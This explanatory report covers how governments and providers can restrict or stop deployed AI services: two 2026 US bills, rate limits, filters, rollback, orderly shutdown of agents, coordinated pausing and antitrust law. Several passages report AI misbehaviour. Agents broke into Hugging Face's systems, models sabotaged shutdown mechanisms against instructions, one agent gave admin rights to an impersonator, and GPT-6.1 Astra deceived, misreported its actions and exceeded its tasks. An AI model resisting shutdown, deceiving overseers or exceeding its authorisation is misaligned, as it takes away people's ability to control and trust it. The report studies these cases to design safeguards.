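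An emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may include the four basic actions that companies must be able to take. The bill does not list switching to a backup or earlier version among them, though its wording probably allows this. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, which federal officials must then verify.

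The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The $20 million maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might prefer the fine to a shutdown, but the government could still ask a court to enforce the order.

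Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 dispute and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its text fits neither case well. Nobody had shown that Fable 5 was involved in the kind of incident the bill requires. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would apply. A court might decide that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company's systems, but the government would have to rely on an untested argument in an emergency.

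### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the government act before an incident. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
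| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Level of harm | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or another listed event without a minimum | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Challenge | Request to the same Secretary, and an appeals court | Expedited hearing, then a district court and an appeals court |
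| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act has better protection against mistakes than the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and would have to justify the order at the hearing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company has to ask the official who issued the order to reconsider it.

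The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also make the government less dependent on what companies choose to report. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

The bill would do little about harm spread across many separate incidents. It covers only deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident, and only if the model helps with a weapon, commits something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Thousands of separate pieces of bad medical advice would not qualify, even if they killed more than 50 people.

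The FRONTIER Act would be the only law federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another dispute like the one over Fable 5, but the government could still try to use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as use by a foreign military.

Neither bill has become law. In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought parts of the wider AI package could reach a vote in December.

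The two bills' supporters also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Lieu opposes using federal rules to limit what states may require. On 19 November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that give more protection, but a week later had not published new bill text.

Another Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto bills and, according to Associated Press, has objected to anything that might slow the industry. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), therefore sees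 openings for bipartisan bills but can't predict their scope or timing.

### Should governments have this power?

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system. The argument is fairly weak for hosted chatbots, because providers can already refuse requests, as Anthropic did within hours. It is stronger for agents and other autonomous systems, because Perez's incident data suggest that the technology to stop them is often missing.

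A government will probably act in an emergency whether or not it has a suitable law. Without one, it will borrow a law with the wrong scope and few safeguards, or put private pressure on the company. A dedicated law could specify in advance what evidence the government needs to order a slowdown or pause, and how a company can challenge the order.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls it very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face breach supports this. The company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, officials wouldn't have known whom to order to stop. A shutdown power is more useful when the harm lasts for weeks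 and its source is known.

Thierer also thinks companies might meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. That risk is a reason to update the standard rather than reject a duty to maintain an off switch. Companies could still compete by shutting down their services faster or keeping better backups.

A more serious worry is that a government could threaten to shut down a company that criticised it or refused a contract. The threat might work even if a court would later overturn the order. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows that a government can be an AI company's regulator and its unhappy customer at the same time. An order that expires unless officials produce new evidence is harder to abuse in this way, so the AI Kill Switch Act's lack of a time limit is a weakness.

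Officials can also make mistakes, such as blaming a model for a fault in a deployer's software. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a wrong order could last a week before even the Secretary answered the company. By then, many customers might have switched providers, and a hospital without a fallback might have treated patients less safely. If the evidence is uncertain, a fast hearing before someone independent would help more than a right to go to court months later.

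An attacker who convincingly impersonated an official could use a shutdown power to switch off a service that millions of people use. Perez therefore argues that companies must be able to verify who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to give it.

Perez would extend emergency powers to cover cloud companies and other infrastructure firms, but only for serious and imminent harm. Each order would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short time and state the conditions for resuming. Covering these firms would let the government reach copies of a model outside the developer's control. A mistaken order could also affect more services, so the limits on scope and time are especially important.

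Neither US bill requires officials to check, before issuing an emergency order, what users would do without the service. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, by having CISA consider backups and critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, not to the users' loss. Congress could require each order to list the critical users who would lose the service and what they could use instead. When there is no time to do this first, officials could issue a short order immediately and add the information within a day or two. They could then exempt any hospital that has no fallback.

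## Choosing what to restrict and how far

A provider that has decided or been ordered to act still has to choose what to restrict. O'Brien and colleagues described five kinds of restriction in 2023, drawing heavily on an earlier list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues. A provider can limit who uses a model, how often they use it, which features they can use, and what they use it for, or it can shut the model down completely. It can also combine these restrictions.

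Providers now have most of these tools. Ansari studied what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered developers in May 2026 and identified 20 ways to govern a model in use. Seven of them restrict use directly, and all four companies offer some form of each. For example, the companies use rate limits to handle billing, prevent abuse and share out capacity, but they could also tighten them after an incident.

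The table runs from the mildest measure to the strongest. The times are estimates for a provider that has prepared well.

| Measure | How fast it acts | Whom it affects most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing sign-ups | Minutes | New customers | Harm through existing accounts |
| Rate limits | Minutes | Heavy users | Rare faults spread over many light users |
| Blocking a function or topic | Minutes for a function; days or weeks for a new filter | People with a legitimate need for it | Requests the filter doesn't recognise |
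| Diverting requests to a weaker model | Minutes, once a filter exists | The same people, but less severely | Unrecognised requests, and faults the weaker model shares |
| Suspending accounts or regions | Minutes | Their users, and the customers of any suspended deployer | People who return through another account or country |
| Returning to an earlier version | Minutes, if it is still running | Everyone using the new version | Older faults |
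| Withdrawing the model | Minutes to hours | Everyone who relies on it | The provider's other models |
| Closing the service | Minutes to hours | All customers | Copies that other people run |

### Freezing sign-ups and limiting requests

A provider can freeze sign-ups by not issuing new accounts or access keys. Existing customers keep their access, so the harm they cause or suffer continues. If a service grows by 4% a month, a one-month freeze leaves usage only about 4% lower than it would have been. A freeze is more useful alongside account suspensions, because it stops suspended users from signing up again. But it also shuts out people who have just lost another provider's service.

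A rate limit caps how many requests each customer can send in a given time. A common way to enforce it is the token bucket algorithm, in which "tokens" are permits to send requests, not units of text. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of permits, and each request uses one. The system adds permits at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses requests and tells the customer's software when to try again.

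Suppose the bucket holds 50 permits and gains 50 a minute, which is the request rate Ansari gives for Anthropic's lowest tier of developers. A customer with a full bucket can send 50 requests at once and then one every 1.2 seconds. In *t* minutes, the customer can send at most 50 + 50*t* requests, or 100 in the first minute and 3,050 in the first hour. If the provider shrinks the bucket to 10 permits and adds only five a minute, the maximum for the first hour falls by about 90%, to 310.

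Customers could get around a limit on requests by putting more text into each one, so providers limit text as well. Anthropic's lowest tier, for example, limited input to 30,000 tokens a minute.

If a rate limit were cut from 50 requests a minute to five, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would not notice, but a company whose software sends thousands of requests an hour would lose most of its service. Rate limits are therefore most useful against misuse that needs many requests. An attacker who needs 10,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards would take a little over three hours at the old limit and about 33 hours at the new one. With ten accounts, though, the attacker could still make 50 attempts a minute.

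### Why a targeted block can do more

The medical chatbot from the earlier example gives 100 dangerous answers in 100 million sessions a day. Limits on individual users would prevent almost none of them, because nearly all the people at risk are light users. The provider could instead turn away 30% of all sessions at random, but this would prevent only about 30% of the dangerous answers, since a limit on total volume reduces harm in proportion to use.

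Now suppose that 2% of sessions concern medicines, and that all the dangerous answers occur in those sessions. The provider adds a filter that blocks 90% of medicine sessions and, by mistake, 1% of the others.

| Measure | Sessions blocked each day | Dangerous answers prevented each day |
|---|---|---|
| Turn away 30% of sessions at random | 30 million | 30 |
| Filter out questions about medicines | 2.8 million | 90 |

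The filter prevents three times as much harm and blocks less than a tenth as many sessions. It only has to recognise the kind of question that leads to a dangerous answer, not the answer itself, which may be very hard to recognise. A targeted block does better than a random cut if the share of harm it prevents is larger than the share of use it blocks. If dangerous answers were spread evenly across subjects, a filter that blocked 2.8% of sessions would prevent only about 2.8% of those answers.

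Even this good filter blocks about 20,000 sessions about medicines for every dangerous answer it prevents, and some of the blocked users may turn to a worse source. The provider could instead send those sessions to the previous version of the model, so that nobody loses the service. If that version gives dangerous answers a tenth as often, users would still receive about 19 a day, 10 from sessions the filter missed and 9 from the older version.

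### Blocking and diverting requests

Blocking a function is usually quicker and more reliable than blocking a topic. The provider can stop a model from browsing the web, running code or making payments by disconnecting the software it uses for those tasks. It can also stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes). O'Brien and colleagues also list reducing how much text the model can handle at once, but they warn that this breaks any program that sends longer requests.

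Blocking a topic takes longer if the provider has to train a new filter. Anthropic announced its new Fable 5 classifier 18 days after the government's order. If the medical chatbot kept running unrestricted for that long, it would give about 1,800 dangerous answers. The provider would do better to start with a broad measure, such as returning everyone to the previous version, and switch to the filter once it is ready.

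Ansari found that the four companies offer filters in quite different ways:

- Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure.
- Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers.
- OpenAI offers a free checking service, which a customer's program has to call separately.
- Google lets customers choose among five levels of strictness for each of four kinds of harmful content.

In an emergency, a provider can tighten a filter on its own servers for everyone at once, but improving a separate checking service protects only the customers who use it. A regulator that orders companies to "filter" a topic would therefore have to specify which kind of filter it means.

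When a filter flags a request, the provider can refuse it or divert it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that its own apps label the answer with the model that wrote it and stay on Opus 4.8 for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback. A company that hasn't turned it on can therefore experience what looks like an outage, while people using the app still get answers.

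Diversion can remove most of a model's extra ability in one field without affecting its abilities in other fields. Anthropic found that, with diversion, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Legitimate security researchers also lose that extra ability.

Providers can restrict a model without telling users. Anthropic did this at launch with some requests for help in developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it later apologised and made the restriction visible. Secrecy can help an investigation, since an attacker who doesn't know about the restriction may reveal more. But other users may mistake a hidden restriction for a fault in their own software, or trust a weaker answer more than they should. Hiding a restriction from one suspected attacker is much easier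 to defend than hiding it from everyone who asks about a subject.

### Suspending accounts and regions

A provider suspends an account by cancelling its login and access keys. When a few identifiable people are responsible for deliberate misuse, this is the least disruptive way to stop it. Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to slow an account down, then suspend it and finally close it.

The account holder may not be the person causing the harm. If one customer of a health app misuses the model, the AI provider may see only the app's API key, and cancelling that key would cut off every patient who uses the app. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that restricting individual users may require deployers to check who their customers are and share some of that information. A deployer could also attach an anonymous identifier to each customer's requests, so that the provider could block one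 person without learning their name.

A provider can block a region by refusing requests that appear to come from there, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. A user's region is easier to identify than their nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check in June 2026. However, people can disguise their location with a VPN. Many AI companies also let customers choose where their requests are processed. Changing that setting moves the computing to another country but doesn't stop anybody from using the model.

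A provider can also suspend all users except those on an approved list. This keeps hospitals and emergency services running, but the approved accounts become valuable to attackers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company rejects this option and withdraws its model from everyone, because the attackers' own AI model may be good enough to help them break into the approved accounts.

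### Going back, withdrawing and closing

To return to an earlier version, the provider redirects all requests to the older model, even those that name the faulty version. All users keep a service but lose the update's improvements, including any safety fixes.

Withdrawing a model is simple while few people depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release in 2016 because of its offensive output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products rely on it. Service contracts that promise near-constant availability can add to the pressure to keep a model running, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for dangerous incidents.

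Closing the whole service makes sense when the provider can't tell which of its models are safe, or when the fault lies in something they all share. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. Automatic monitoring first cuts off all but a few essential customers. When the problem continues, the security team shuts the model down at five in the morning without waking the chief executive, as its written plan allows. The company then keeps its earlier models offline until it has tested them for the same behaviour.

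The toolkit's strongest options are cutting power to the machines and destroying the model's weights. Cutting power also stops anything else running on those machines. Destroying the weights can't be undone and would remove evidence, so it should wait until investigators have finished. Neither option affects copies of the model elsewhere.

### Copies outside the provider's control

A cloud company that runs its own copy of a model has to apply the restriction too. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require partners with a copy of the model's weights to apply the developer's restrictions. After a stop, the provider can check each route to the model by sending a test request through it every minute.

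The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. Google, for example, hosts Anthropic models and adds its own check for images of child sexual abuse to Anthropic's filters. A provider that tightens a filter on its own servers therefore has to ask each host whether the change applies there too.

Downloaded weights are much harder to deal with, because the developer can't recall them. People who run their own copies can ignore rate limits, remove separate filters and retrain the model so it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Ansari judged that none of the 20 mechanisms would be adequate against a government running a model on its own machines, and that 17 would be useless or nearly so.

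Cloud companies may still be able to stop some of these copies, since serving a large model to many people takes a lot of computing power, which operators often rent. They first have to identify the customer running the model, and O'Brien and colleagues say this would require forensic work. Cloud companies cannot stop a small model running on somebody's own computer.

### Agents stopped in mid-task

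An agent that is stopped suddenly may leave a task half done, whereas a chatbot leaves only an unfinished answer. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 appointments to a hospital's new booking system, deleting each batch of old entries before it creates the new ones. If the provider cuts it off after 600 deletions and 550 new entries, 50 patients have no appointment, and the hospital may not know who they are.

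Perez compares this problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the explosion operators were trying to prevent. US workplace law therefore allows for dangerous work to end "in a safe and orderly manner". An agent can also leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent to other systems, and somebody has to deal with each of them.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the last few steps from an agent's record reverses neither a change to a file nor a request already sent to another system. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proper rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a saved state from before the problem, and then takes a compensating action for each later step that affected the outside world. The system might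 cancel a booking or refund a payment, but it can't undo the disclosure once someone has read a confidential email.

Programmers can write compensating actions in advance for software that always follows the same steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that this is harder with agents because many decide the order of their steps as they go. Rollback can also cause new damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that found five kinds of failure in how agent software saves and restores its state. In one demonstration, a payment went through twice.

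Preventing half-finished changes is easier than repairing them. The software can hold an agent's emails, payments and deletions in a queue and check them before releasing them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this has reduced irreversible mistakes. A provider that has to stop the agent can discard whatever is still in the queue.

### An orderly stop

In an orderly stop, the provider first refuses new tasks but lets running ones continue for a short, fixed time, perhaps ten minutes. Programs whose tasks are refused should get an error that clearly means the service has stopped, because they will keep retrying if they get the usual rate-limit error.

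During those ten minutes, the system sorts the running tasks. An agent that is only reading or drafting can save its work and stop at once. An agent in the middle of linked changes, such as the one moving appointments, should finish the current batch if that is safe, then record what it has done and what remains. The system also cancels tasks scheduled for later. When the time is up, it stops everything still running and gives the unfinished cases to a person.

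If the agents themselves are doing the damage, the provider should cut them off immediately. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute grace period would cost more than $70 million. The provider needs to be able to stop agents either immediately or gradually, and can do both in one incident by cutting off the dangerous agents and winding down the rest.

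Neither kind should depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. An agent can also obey too easily. In one documented case, an agent deleted its own files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

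A stop is more reliable if it acts on the ordinary software around the model. An agent can't send a payment after the bank has cancelled its access key, whatever the model writes. But cancelling every key at once may prevent the agent from finishing the last batch of appointments. The operator can instead replace the keys with temporary ones that allow only this clean-up. If the model's judgment is the problem, a person or a simpler program should do that work.

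The provider should contact hospitals and other critical users first, before the stop if possible, and by telephone if they have to switch to manual work. Email and a public notice are enough for most others. The message should tell users what has stopped, what they can use instead, where to find their unfinished work and when to expect the next update, even if the provider can't yet say when it will restore the service.

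Companies routinely delete records, so a provider should start preserving evidence as soon as it suspects a serious incident. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. The provider should suspend routine deletion and ask affected customers to save their own records. It also needs to keep the exact model, filters and settings that were in use, because investigators may not be able to reproduce the fault without them.

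## Getting several providers and countries to act together

Stopping one service, even in an orderly way, will not end the harm if rival services have the same fault or attackers can do as much damage with another company's model. In those cases, other providers have to act too.

### When one provider's stop is enough

| Source of the danger | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| One provider's update | A new version of a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice | That provider and any cloud company running a copy |
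| A model under several products | Ten health apps send their requests to the same faulty model | The model's provider, whose stop reaches all ten apps |
| A component that several providers use | The same safety filter fails at four companies | All four |
| A technique that works on many models | A published jailbreak gets past five companies' safeguards | All five |
| Users moving to an equally dangerous rival | Most of a withdrawn chatbot's users choose one with the same fault | The rivals that receive most of those users |

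The first provider to find a fault can check whether its rivals' services have the same one by using their public services to rerun the conversations that revealed it. Anthropic did a similar check when it tried the Fable 5 exploit on eight other models.

Providers can act together without all shutting down. If the first provider's rivals block only the dangerous subject, they become safe substitutes, and the first provider has a much better reason to stop under the earlier decision rule.

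### Why a rival may stay open

In this invented example, providers A and B each earn $10 million a day from services with the same flaw. If one stops alone, half of its business moves to the other. The public blames the whole industry for the harm, so each company also loses 60 cents for every dollar the two earn together. The table shows each company's daily result in millions of dollars.

| | B stops | B stays open |
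|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: +6 |
| **A stays open** | A: +6, B: −9 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If both companies stay open, each earns 10 and loses 12. If only A stops, B earns 15 and each company loses 9. Both would be better off if both stopped than if both stayed open, but each does better by staying open whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Easy switching between providers protects users during a stop, but it also gives each provider less reason to stop first. If 80% of A's business moved to B instead of half, B would gain 7.2 by staying open, and A would lose 10.8 by stopping alone.

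A fine of more than $7 million a day for staying open would make stopping the better choice for both companies in the original example. Making each company pay for the harm its own service causes could also work. If a company had to pay $1.20 for every dollar it earned, staying open would lose money whatever its rival did. But courts would have to trace the harm to a particular service, which is hard when the harm is spread over many users.

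Real companies may behave better than the table suggests, since they deal with each other repeatedly and care about their reputations. Still, experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) give much the same explanation for why no AI company can credibly slow its development alone. Appeals to conscience have a poor record too. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause training large models for six months, but no company did (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

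### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers of the most advanced models to stop together. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research.
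3. The other developers are told, and they do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outside body overseeing the work.
5. The developers resume only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one for stopping.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

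| Version | What makes developers pause | Who tells the others | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer | One company can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The developer | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
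| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | One organisation gets a great deal of power |
| Required pausing | A law | The regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby for weak ones |

They liked voluntary pausing least and thought the mutual auditor offered a good balance between what would work and what companies might accept. They wanted the law to require pauses eventually. They acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, because nobody had tried it.

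A leading developer might abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose running the tests openly and protecting whistleblowers, reasoning that a fake pause would need the help of too many employees to stay secret.

### What changes when the service is already running

The scheme mostly concerns models in development, but in some ways it would be easier to apply to running services. Alaga and Schuett left open how to decide whether two models are similar enough for both to pause. After an incident, each provider can test this by running the recorded conversations through its own model to see whether it fails in the same way.

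Compliance is also easier to check for limits on AI services than for limits on training. A company can train a model in secret, but anyone with an account can send a test request to a public service. An auditor could do this every few minutes, using different accounts so that the provider couldn't recognise the test. The auditor would still need inside access to check services that only selected customers can use.

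Stopping services already in use creates a different problem, because when providers stop together, customers lose the substitutes that make a stop bearable. Suppose three providers that serve 80% of all demand find the same flaw and shut down together. If the remaining companies can handle 15% more than their current load, they can absorb only 3% of total demand, leaving 77% unserved. A hospital that had arranged a second supplier might lose both at the same time.

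Providers should restrict their services only as much as the danger requires, for example by blocking one subject or returning to earlier versions without the flaw. If they need to take their models offline for repairs, they could do so one at a time while the others run with a temporary filter. That way, critical users could keep at least one supplier throughout. But agreeing on when each service will be available would increase the providers' legal risk.

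### A stop agreed in advance: stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges share a rule for halting trading, based on how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes |
| 13% | They halt for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | They close for the day |

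Stock exchanges introduced the first version of their circuit breakers, which halt trading, after the crash of October 1987. The current rule covers every exchange, so none can gain business by staying open. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 pm, and each can happen only once a day.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th, the index had fallen 7% about a second after the market opened. The index kept falling after some of the halts but never reached a 13% drop. This is consistent with the halts giving traders time to think, though the market might have stopped falling anyway.

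Traders who expect a trading halt may rush to sell while they still can, which would push prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled this mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, prices become more volatile near the threshold and are more likely to reach it.

Trading halts may have caused a rush to sell in China in January 2016, when its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt if the index moved 5% and closure for the day if it moved 7%. Both were triggered on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were so close together that traders had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. A working group of US exchanges and other market participants found little sign of such a rush in March 2020, but it had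 data from only four days of halts, and the exchanges were evaluating their own rule.

AI providers could copy the idea of a short first step that causes little disruption. After a credible report of an incident, each provider might test its own model for the same problem within a few hours. If several models failed, those providers could block the dangerous function for a day while they investigated. They would withdraw the models only if the block didn't work.

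AI providers would have more trouble than stock exchanges choosing a trigger. Everyone can see a stock index, but no public number measures how much harm AI services are doing. The closest equivalent may be the share of recorded dangerous requests on which each model fails. People might also rush to use a model before an expected stop. Attackers could try to finish their work, and ordinary customers might submit a week's worth of documents in an hour. Providers could discourage this by tightening rate limits before they announce a restriction.

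### What competition law allows

US stock exchanges can halt trading together because their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approved a rule for doing so. AI companies have no such approval, and competitors that agree to supply less generally risk violating US antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, a test known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal without considering any justification, and Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause of AI services could easily look like an agreement to limit output.

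Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but a company would be taking a considerable risk. If it lost, it might have to pay triple damages.

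Felstead sees little legal risk in voluntary pausing, since it involves no agreement. He sees considerable risk in a contract among developers, and separate contracts with one auditor fall in between. Commitments, notifications and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Using an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived a case in July against Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same pricing software. The court found the claim of an unlawful agreement plausible, partly because the hotels allegedly gave the software nonpublic data and mostly followed its recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. A safety auditor wouldn't recommend prices, but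 a plaintiff could still argue that rivals were using the auditor to coordinate supply.

The safest approach for now is probably for providers to share evidence and decide separately how to respond. A provider could send its rivals a description of the flaw and the requests that trigger it, without discussing what anyone will do next. US agencies accepted a similar practice for cyber threats in 2014, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They said that properly designed sharing of technical information about these threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Their statement doesn't settle whether AI companies can coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

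The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, in December 2024. They had not replaced them by February 2026, when they asked for comments on new ones, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include clear protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity in the new guidelines.

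AI companies have also sought an exemption. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules under such an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

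Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. That could work for a plan agreed before an incident, but a company is unlikely to get one in the first hours of an emergency.

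Guidance also wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Their evidence includes Amodei's public call for slower progress and the other companies' public replies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Customers who lost a service they had paid for could probably show damage more easily than subscribers who have to wait longer for a better model.

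European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those that bring improvements consumers share, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. An agreement to restrict a dangerous function briefly and narrowly might qualify, but companies would have to judge that themselves.

A government order would avoid much of this uncertainty. Felstead notes that companies obeying a binding law are plainly not conspiring. A regulator with the power to stop services could send each affected provider a separate order with the same start time and conditions. Providers would then not need to negotiate with their rivals, and no provider would gain by staying open.

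### What companies did in 2026

The main calls for joint action in 2026 concerned the development of new models. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Nolan notes that they didn't ask any company to slow down at that point.

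Amodei went further on 12 September and asked the industry to slow the development of more powerful models. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that Amodei's first step was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's. They could also help after an incident, because they would already know the company's systems and could quickly confirm whether a model had a reported flaw.

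Two weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report its own actions accurately, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

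OpenAI's decision to scrap a model release shows that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals, at least when it gives up little by doing so. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had just added two more models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. No customer lost a working service, and by November Gray Swan was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Withdrawing a popular model from millions of users would have been much harder.

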